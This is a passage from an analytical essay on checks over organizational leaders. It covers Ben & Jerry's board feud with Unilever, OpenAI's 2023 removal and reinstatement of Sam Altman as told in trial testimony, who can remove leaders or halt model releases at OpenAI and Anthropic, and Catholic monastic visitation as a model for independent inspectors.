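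Later events make it harder to call these guardians insulated. In December 2025 Magnum changed the company's bylaws to limit directors to nine years of service, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct, which they say would have given Magnum control over their personal phones. By late January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), only two directors were left, both linked to Magnum or Unilever. The 2000 agreement had forbidden the owner to remove independent directors on its own, and the directors argue that disqualifying them amounts to removing them. Fried and Reiter reply that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years, while the damage was happening.

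A federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth on August 21, 2026. He acknowledged that the board's authority over the company was "in tension" with the limits on its directors' power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). But he held that the agreement didn't let them sue on the company's behalf. This seriously weakens the board as a guardian, because it must rely on the other side's goodwill to uphold rights its directors can't enforce. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments also survive.

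Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen says the company appointed them improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors may prove independent, but what happened to their predecessors could discourage them from challenging the company.

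The old board had its own weakness, because nobody trusted by both sides could examine its members. *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, September 2026) describes counterclaims in which Magnum accuses Mittal of abusive conduct and of appointing friends to the board over independent candidates. Magnum also says she channeled about $350,000 from the company's foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer calls this character assassination over her support for Palestinian rights, and says Unilever executives had denounced the same allegations as slander. She has sued for defamation (*Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

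No court has ruled on whether the accusations are true. The directors, who had chosen one another, say that an audit of the foundation found no wrongdoing, but also that Unilever never let them see the report. Unilever ordered both that audit and a later investigation of Mittal while her board was suing the company.

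## Why was OpenAI's removal of its chief executive reversed?

Unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI's directors could fire their chief executive. They fired Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back.

Early accounts of Sam Altman's removal and return relied heavily on unnamed sources. In 2024 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued Altman and the company, and most of the main figures testified under oath in the case. Their testimony, much of which became public at a trial in spring 2026, corrects those accounts in several places.

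### A board with the power to act

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI chose its own members, and by November 2023 it had shrunk to six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three held no shares in the company, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's dismissal. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) puts Microsoft's investment at $13 billion, but Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran OpenAI.

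Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said it had not seemed feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons. Four of the remaining six were willing to dismiss him, a majority they would lose if any one of the four changed sides.

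### Evidence that came mostly from one executive

The directors had their own reasons to distrust Altman. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, live coverage of the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She testified that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in the same coverage that the directors also thought Altman had hidden his interest in an OpenAI investment fund. Altman testified that he had held the position only temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from the fund.

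Much of the other evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently shared it with him directly. A year later she was giving screenshots to Sutskever, who was discussing Altman with the three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever to put the evidence together. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and sent it to the three directors by disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

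Sutskever's testimony gives Murati a much larger part in the revolt than early reports did, which often cast him as its leader. It also shows how little anyone had checked. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor where Altman previously worked, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. In the memo, Sutskever suggested people whom the board might want to interview, but he recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing them. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

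The accusations against Altman could be true even if the evidence was secondhand. Murati had worked with him every day, and in 2026 she repeated under oath that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever didn't withdraw his accusation, although he had a financial reason to be gentle with OpenAI. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* puts his stake in the company at about $7 billion, though he also runs a competing lab.

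### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. When they told him, they would say only that he had not been consistently candid. Altman later testified in court that he called a blog post "a terrible way to execute it" and that the directors replied it was too late to stop (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

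In its announcement, the board repeated the phrase about candor, gave no examples, and attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process". But Toner testified that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled their personnel files or sought Microsoft's views. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

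OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. She had a point in principle, since the nonprofit existed to make advanced AI benefit humanity and not to keep itself in business, but it was a terrible thing to tell frightened executives. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, while Toner thought it worth considering. Practical obstacles soon ended the talks.

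By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. She had already begun helping Altman return. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages between Murati and Altman over 14 hours. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Murati's explanation was that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process.

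Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group, as Good Morning America reported, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. On Monday employees published a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Murati's name came first on the letter, which more than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Field puts the eventual number above 750.

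Sutskever signed too, so the board no longer had a majority for keeping Altman out. The Wall Street Journal later wrote that he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but he said under oath that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. At the trial he described his reversal as "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt to keep the company from being destroyed.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he called their views suggestions. As concessions to the old directors, Altman came back without a seat on the board, and the new directors hired outside lawyers to investigate what had happened.

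### What the lawyers and the jury decided

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board restored his seat on the day the summary was published.

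That last finding is narrow, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it isn't obliged to dismiss, and most dismissals are probably of this kind. David Schizer, the law professor behind the test for monitors, testified as Musk's paid expert that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. He assumed facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

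WilmerHale had far better access to the evidence than any reporter, but OpenAI never released the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Even so, a finding that Altman should be removed would have restarted the crisis they had joined to end. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that in her view the firm had not told the public what really happened, though she is hardly neutral because she has children with Musk.

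The trial also didn't settle whether Altman had lied to his board. Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

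Altman denies that he was dishonest. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings" (California Insider, *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*).

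### Was the dismissal about safety?

WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead the directors to fire Altman in 2023, although many outsiders assumed at the time that they had fired him for building AI too fast. Shear, who asked about the reasons before taking the job, said publicly that week that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Murati, whose complaints supplied much of the evidence, testified that hers were "completely management related".

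Other evidence suggests that safety concerns contributed to the removal. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people at most work). Murati testified that Altman had not told her the truth about whether a new model needed review by an internal safety board, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. During the crisis, she also texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi".

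These accounts fit together if the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, without having a particular dangerous product in mind. A board that meets a few times a year must rely on the chief executive's word about safety tests, and McCauley testified that the stakes were about to get much higher. The best-supported explanation for the dismissal is therefore a loss of trust, which mattered more to these directors because of what they believed about AI. It does not explain why the dismissal was reversed.

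### Why did the staff revolt?

Money is the most obvious explanation. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, according to press reports at the time. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer also made it less risky for employees to threaten to leave, especially after it promised to match their pay. In Hirschman's terms, their easy exit gave their voice unusual force.

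The signers wrote that the board had undermined both the company and its mission. People with shares to sell might have written that whatever their real motive. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for superhuman AI, testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She later left OpenAI after it dissolved her team, so she probably didn't sign out of loyalty to Altman.

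Employees also felt affection for Altman and for their colleagues. Hundreds posted hearts or the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". A chief executive who has hired people, raised the money for their salaries and led them through a huge success would probably inspire some of this affection even at a company with no ideological mission.

The number of signatures can't separate these motives, because each employee's choice depended on everyone else's. Suppose an engineer thought the board was right. She could stay if most of her colleagues did, but if 600 of them went to Microsoft, she would be left at a company with few staff and nearly worthless shares. Once she expected the others to sign, it made sense for her to sign too, whatever she thought of Altman. Refusing would also have made her one of the few people missing from a list that everyone could read.

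Money probably did the most to make the revolt nearly unanimous, since it gave people who disagreed about Altman and about AI the same reason to sign. This is an inference from the circumstances, because nobody surveyed the signers privately. Shared belief had a less predictable effect. It helped produce directors who were willing to fire a successful chief executive, but it also gave many of the staff an argument for opposing them, because they too thought they were defending the mission.

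### What the directors could have prepared

OpenAI's board clearly met two of the four conditions for a working check. The directors received information, though late and mostly from one executive, and they had the legal power to act on it.

The four directors' independence was more doubtful. Sutskever had made the accusations against Altman and also helped decide on them. Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever had once supported removing her from the board. Brockman had also supported removing her, and had wanted D'Angelo to leave or step back from some decisions because D'Angelo's company, Quora, had launched a competing chatbot, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. All this made it easy for Altman's supporters to challenge the decision, though it doesn't show that the directors judged him wrongly.

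The decision was reversed within five days, so it failed the fourth condition, that it survive the reaction. Sutskever blamed haste, inexperience and poor legal advice. Nadella called the board's conduct "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about what Altman had done.

The directors could have suspended Altman on full pay while an outside law firm interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo. Employees would then only have had to wait, rather than accept a verdict on a man many of them admired without seeing any evidence. For much the same reason, Southern Baptists found it easier to vote for an inquiry than Socialist Workers Party delegates did to reject a finished verdict. Altman might have used the time to win over one of the four directors, which is presumably why they hurried, but he won over Sutskever in three days anyway.

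The directors also needed a successor who would defend the decision. They announced their "utmost confidence" in Murati, but by Toner's account Murati wanted them to legitimize the decision before she would stay on, while Toner thought only Murati could do that. The directors should have settled who would defend it before Friday. If Murati had refused to tell the staff what she had told Sutskever, they would have known to find someone else or wait.

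Employees also needed at least one concrete reason for the removal. The directors may have kept quiet to protect Murati and the other executives who had confided in them. But they could have disclosed that Altman released ChatGPT without telling the board, which would not have exposed any informant. They could also have spoken to Thrive beforehand and told employees what would happen to the share sale, although Thrive might still have pulled out.

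Better preparation might have divided the staff, but it would not have removed Microsoft's advantage. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology, the computers to run it and the money to hire everyone who had built it. OpenAI had granted the license in a series of deals that began in 2019. By November 2023, the board could not stop the staff from leaving together, even though it had the legal power to fire anyone at the company.

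## Who can overrule the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make his dismissal last. Since then, OpenAI has reorganized under conditions set by two state attorneys general, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public under a new charter. Both labs have complicated structures, so this section focuses on who can remove the chief executive and who can stop the release of a model.

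### Removing OpenAI's chief executive

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit that controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, a power OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake in the company at 26 percent, which would not normally be enough to choose a board.

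The company's directors can dismiss Altman, and if they refuse, the Foundation's directors can replace them with people who will.

The second route adds little to the first, because the Foundation's board and the company's board are mostly the same people. When Fried and Reiter examined the new structure, the Foundation had put all but one of its directors on the company's board. If those directors had decided to keep Altman, the Foundation could not have overruled them unless most of its board had changed their minds. The Foundation's board also still appoints its own members.

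The overlap also affects how the directors see the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the charity better than earlier proposals, which would have left it mostly giving out grants. But she said that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Delaware's attorney general set conditions that slightly reduce the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but may not sit on it. OpenAI also had a year to find at least one more Foundation director who would stay off the company's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who is a non-voting observer on the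 company's board.

Christiano knows far more about AI safety than most company directors. He is also an insider, having led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and served as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Few people understand the subject well enough to judge a lab's safety work, and many of them have worked for a lab or helped to oversee one. He and Kolter can warn the other directors about problems but can't outvote them.

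Another condition requires the company's directors to disregard investors' interests when deciding matters of safety and security. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only large shareholders could sue to enforce such a duty, and they would have little reason to. OpenAI made its promises to state officials, who have a reason to enforce them and the power to take a charity's leaders to court, as happened to leaders of the National Rifle Association.

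The state attorneys general can also agree to change the terms. Fortune (2026), in an article about Fried and Reiter's paper, quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The source's reason was that "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants." This is speculation, but OpenAI has changed its structure several times as it needed more money.

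### Stopping a release at OpenAI

A decision to release a new OpenAI model normally goes through three steps:

1. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The Safety and Security Committee can require changes or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

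The third step is the strongest formal power over releases at either lab, because the committee doesn't need to persuade the chief executive or the company's board. The committee is also more independent than it was when OpenAI created it in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Kolter became chair.

But Altman's decision stands unless the committee acts, so the committee has to learn about a problem before the release and understand it well enough to intervene. The 2022 board didn't know about ChatGPT's release in advance, and Helen Toner, one of its members, learned of it from Twitter. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings makes that less likely to happen again, but most of what he hears there comes from managers who want to release the model, and a part-time committee can't repeat all the company's tests.

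The committee's members face the overlap problem too. When Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, every other director on his committee was responsible for both the company's business and its safety. A halt could cost OpenAI billions of dollars, and those directors would have to explain the loss to investors.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors?

Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has no similar agreement with a state. It relies on its charter, which divides the company's votes among five classes of shares. Anthropic closed its initial public offering on November 20, 2026, after selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days earlier, sets out what each class can do.

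| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

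*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses the final prospectus to explain how these votes produce a board. The general vote elects three of the seven directors. The founders hold a majority of that vote, so they choose all three if they agree. The trust elects the other four.

Public investors therefore can't elect anyone without the founders' help. Amazon, with 14.6 percent of the stock, and Google, with 13.4 percent, are the two largest outside investors for which Zinner gives figures, and neither can vote in these elections. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), selling more Class A shares won't dilute the founders' majority either. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

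Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, are two of the seven founders. If the board dismissed him as chief executive, the founders could still keep him on the board as a director. Dismissing him would normally take four votes on a full board, and the trust elects four directors. Those four could dismiss him against the wishes of the founders' three directors, but only if all four agreed.

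The directors elected by Anthropic's trust first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, points out that his seat was still vacant in October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote about his own job. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. Good directors are hard to find, but it is odd that the trust, whose main power is to elect four directors, left one of those seats empty for at least five months.

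### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic created the trust because it thought public benefit status alone would not make its directors accountable to anyone except stockholders. The trustees were supposed to make the directors accountable to others as well.

The trust is meant to have five trustees, but it had a vacancy when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote after telling a committee of Anthropic's board, so the trust is self-appointing, like most charity boards. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Anthropic's founders were involved in choosing the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

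*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Bernanke joined in July 2026 and Stubbs in October.

The recent appointments probably make the trustees less likely to share the founders' blind spots. A former central banker and an astronomer established their reputations long before Anthropic existed, and neither needs its approval. But none of the four built a career in AI safety research. They may be well placed to notice when an executive is evasive or a forecast makes no sense, but less able to judge whether a model's safety tests were good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded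 that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the trust. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he did anything improper as a trustee, and companies often hire people they have come to respect. But a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if he owns no shares. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce this problem with little downside.

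### The director whom employees can keep

The trust has less control over one of its four board seats than over the other three. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve when the trust appoints this "designated" director or removes the director without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then decide by vote.

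Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because a single body, the trust, controls most of its board seats. The trust's power over the board therefore makes it legal for Amodei, one of the executives the trust is supposed to check, to help challenge its choice of director.

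This rule may not matter in most years, but it could decide a serious dispute. For example, the trustees might believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model. They can't order a halt, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, but they can advise the executives and ask the directors to step in. If three of the trust's directors agreed but the designated director sided with the founders' three, the board would vote four to three to release the model. If the trustees then tried to replace the designated director and the nominating committee objected, the question would go to the employees.

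The employees might well back the trustees, since many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. But they also own shares that a delay could make less valuable, and most know the founders better than the trustees. A similar mixture of belief, money and affection helped Altman at OpenAI in 2023. The vote at Anthropic would at least follow a known procedure, unlike a letter circulated over a frantic weekend. But the company could release the model before the employees had voted.

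It is also unclear who at Anthropic must approve a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The trust elected both directors, which gives it a way to get information about risk without going through a founder.

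### Who can end the trust?

Anthropic's investors have been able to get rid of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust since it began, but only by a supermajority, a vote well above half. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, calls the trust a "modest experiment" and describes the investors' power as a safeguard for stockholders. The required supermajority grows over time, on the theory that the trust will need more protection as the company's technology becomes more powerful.

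Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because this "kill switch" should make the trustees cautious. They expect future companies with mission guardians to copy it.

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked labs' safety practices, doubted Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The site also argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

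The two sides largely agree that the trustees will act cautiously, but disagree about whether that is good. On the day of the announcement, a six-month delay to a dangerous model would look much the same to an investor as a reckless boycott, because both would cost a great deal of money. A kill switch that deters reckless boycotts will therefore also deter some delays to dangerous models. Fried and Reiter's argument gets stronger, and their critics' weaker, the more likely trustees are to misjudge the situation compared with investors.

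The public offering has changed who could end the trust. Suppose that doing so took two-thirds of the general vote. The founders have 50.1 percent, so they would also need about a third of the Class A votes. The other shareholders have 49.9 percent and could not reach two-thirds without the founders. The two-thirds figure is invented, and the trust's rules may count votes differently. But Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, also concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them.

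If that is right, the usual description of the override is misleading. It began as protection for investors against trustees who might go too far. Now the founders would have a large say in whether it was used, and two of them are the executives whom the trust is supposed to check. They would still need allies, so they wouldn't control the override on their own. But a trustee considering a fight with the chief executive has to think about what employees, as well as investors, think of him.

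Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company then. KSL reports that the board will also divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, so that shareholders can replace only some of them in any one year. This protects the directors from shareholders with a good complaint as much as from a hostile buyer.

### What Anthropic had not published

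The exact rules for ending the trust are in a document that Anthropic had not made public before it filed for its offering. On October 7, loops listed two unpublished documents: the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, and a voting agreement, which might commit the trust to elect directors in certain ways. The charter at the time gave shareholders no way to override the trust without the trustees' consent, so loops reasoned that the trust agreement had to contain one. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported two weeks later that the trust had enormous influence under undisclosed terms.

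The prospectus has since described the main powers in much more detail, but a summary is less useful than the agreement itself because disputes tend to be about the exceptions. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever spent years arguing over the wording of their agreement. Anthropic could publish both of its agreements in full without revealing anything about its technology.

Outsiders also know little about how either lab's overseers use their powers. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that a company's governance is hard to judge because the law requires so little disclosure. A committee that never objects might be overseeing an unusually careful company or failing to ask questions.

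### The promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic changed a rule that would have limited its own leaders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe, regardless of what other developers did. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It dropped the promise to pause alone and added a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of the company's models.

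Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also thought that no developer could meet some of the strictest safety requirements alone, and that governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023.

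This argument may be right, since a pause by one lab out of five might achieve very little. But any lab that simply wanted to keep going would make the same argument, and Anthropic could have used it in 2023, when it made the promise. OpenAI had already reserved a similar right in 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

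Under the old policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust, so the trustees had a right to be heard but no veto. They also could not have relied on the directors they appointed to outvote the rest, because those directors did not become a majority until April. It's possible that the trustees found the company's reasons convincing and would have approved the change anyway. In that case the check worked as designed, and people who dislike the result disagree with the trustees' judgment rather than with the structure.

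Either way, the promise was weaker than it looked. It was meant to bind the company when stopping would be most expensive, but the people who would have had to stop could rewrite it before then. A promise to a state attorney general, like OpenAI's, is harder to change because somebody outside the company has to agree.

The change was still causing trouble for Anthropic when the company went public. Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own but would accept outside evaluators working inside the company. He also noted that Anthropic's central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

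On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

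The signatures show widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not agreement on what it did wrong. Some signers were safety researchers who wanted Anthropic to slow down, while others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The central criticism, that Anthropic made a promise about pausing and then withdrew it, is still true.

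Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), which carries the interview, reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. Kreps also described a Silicon Valley bubble whose members sincerely think their work is good for humanity. If she is right, a board could approve every change of this kind without anyone feeling they had abandoned the mission.

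### Two labs without mission guardians

Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable body above their leaders. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without it. The lab is now part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. A board responsible for other people's money and reputation can dismiss Google's executives, but not against Page and Brin's wishes. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it dropped that status the following year. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, which Musk controls, and nobody inside the company can realistically overrule him.

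### The four conditions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Compared with those two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have real checks on their leaders. The table shows whether the arrangements in force in late November 2026 meet the four conditions of a working check.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The information arrives | Kolter and Christiano can attend company board meetings, but managers supply most of the evidence | Two directors elected by the trust form the safety and risk committee; the trustees themselves are further from daily work |
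| Someone independent judges it | Most Foundation directors have also served on the company's board; Kolter and Christiano do not | Trustees own no stake and sit outside the board, but they choose their successors, and one left for a job at the company |
| That person has power to act | Strong: the committee can halt a release, and the Foundation can replace the company's directors | Indirect: the trust elects four of seven directors, employees can decide a dispute over one of them, and trustees can't halt a release |
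| The decision survives the reaction | Uncertain: state conditions protect the structure, but staff could still leave together, as they threatened to in 2023 | Untested: the founders elect three directors, and they may be able to overrule the trust with employees' support |

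## Must inspectors be independent of the shared belief?

The people who oversee OpenAI and Anthropic learn most of what they know about the companies from the managers they oversee. An inspector can help by going into an organization to read its records and question its staff. Her independence can mean three things. She is independent of the leader if the leader can't choose, reward or punish her. She is independent of the organization's money if her income doesn't rely on it. She is independent of its belief if she could decide that the organization is harming its cause, or that the cause is mistaken, without losing her faith or her friends.

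An inspector can have one kind of independence without the others. An accountant hired by the well-digging charity may care nothing about wells, but he hopes the charity will hire him again next year. An unpaid volunteer from another water charity has no fee to lose, but she may agree with the director that a scandal would leave villages without water.

### Monks who inspect monks

Catholic monasteries have used fellow believers as inspectors for centuries. In a visitation, superiors from other houses of the same order periodically inspect a monastery. Each Benedictine abbey governs itself and elects its own abbot, but it also belongs to a federation called a congregation, which sends visitors every four or five years. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) describes how representatives of the abbeys elect the congregation's president from one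 of its own houses.

The Cistercians, who follow the same rule of St. Benedict more strictly, choose visitors differently. The abbot of the monastery that founded a house normally inspects it. Scourmont Abbey's *Statute on Regular Visitation*, which covers the order's Trappist branch, allows him to send someone else and requires him to do so at least once every six years for a monastery of nuns. The head of the order can also visit.

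A medieval Cistercian visitor checked the abbey's debts and gave each monk a chance to air grievances in private, according to the University of Sheffield. Benedictine visitors now use both questionnaires and interviews, and they ask about abuse of authority as well as money. Church law, as reproduced by Canon Law Ninja, requires members to answer a visitor truthfully and forbids anyone to divert them from doing so.

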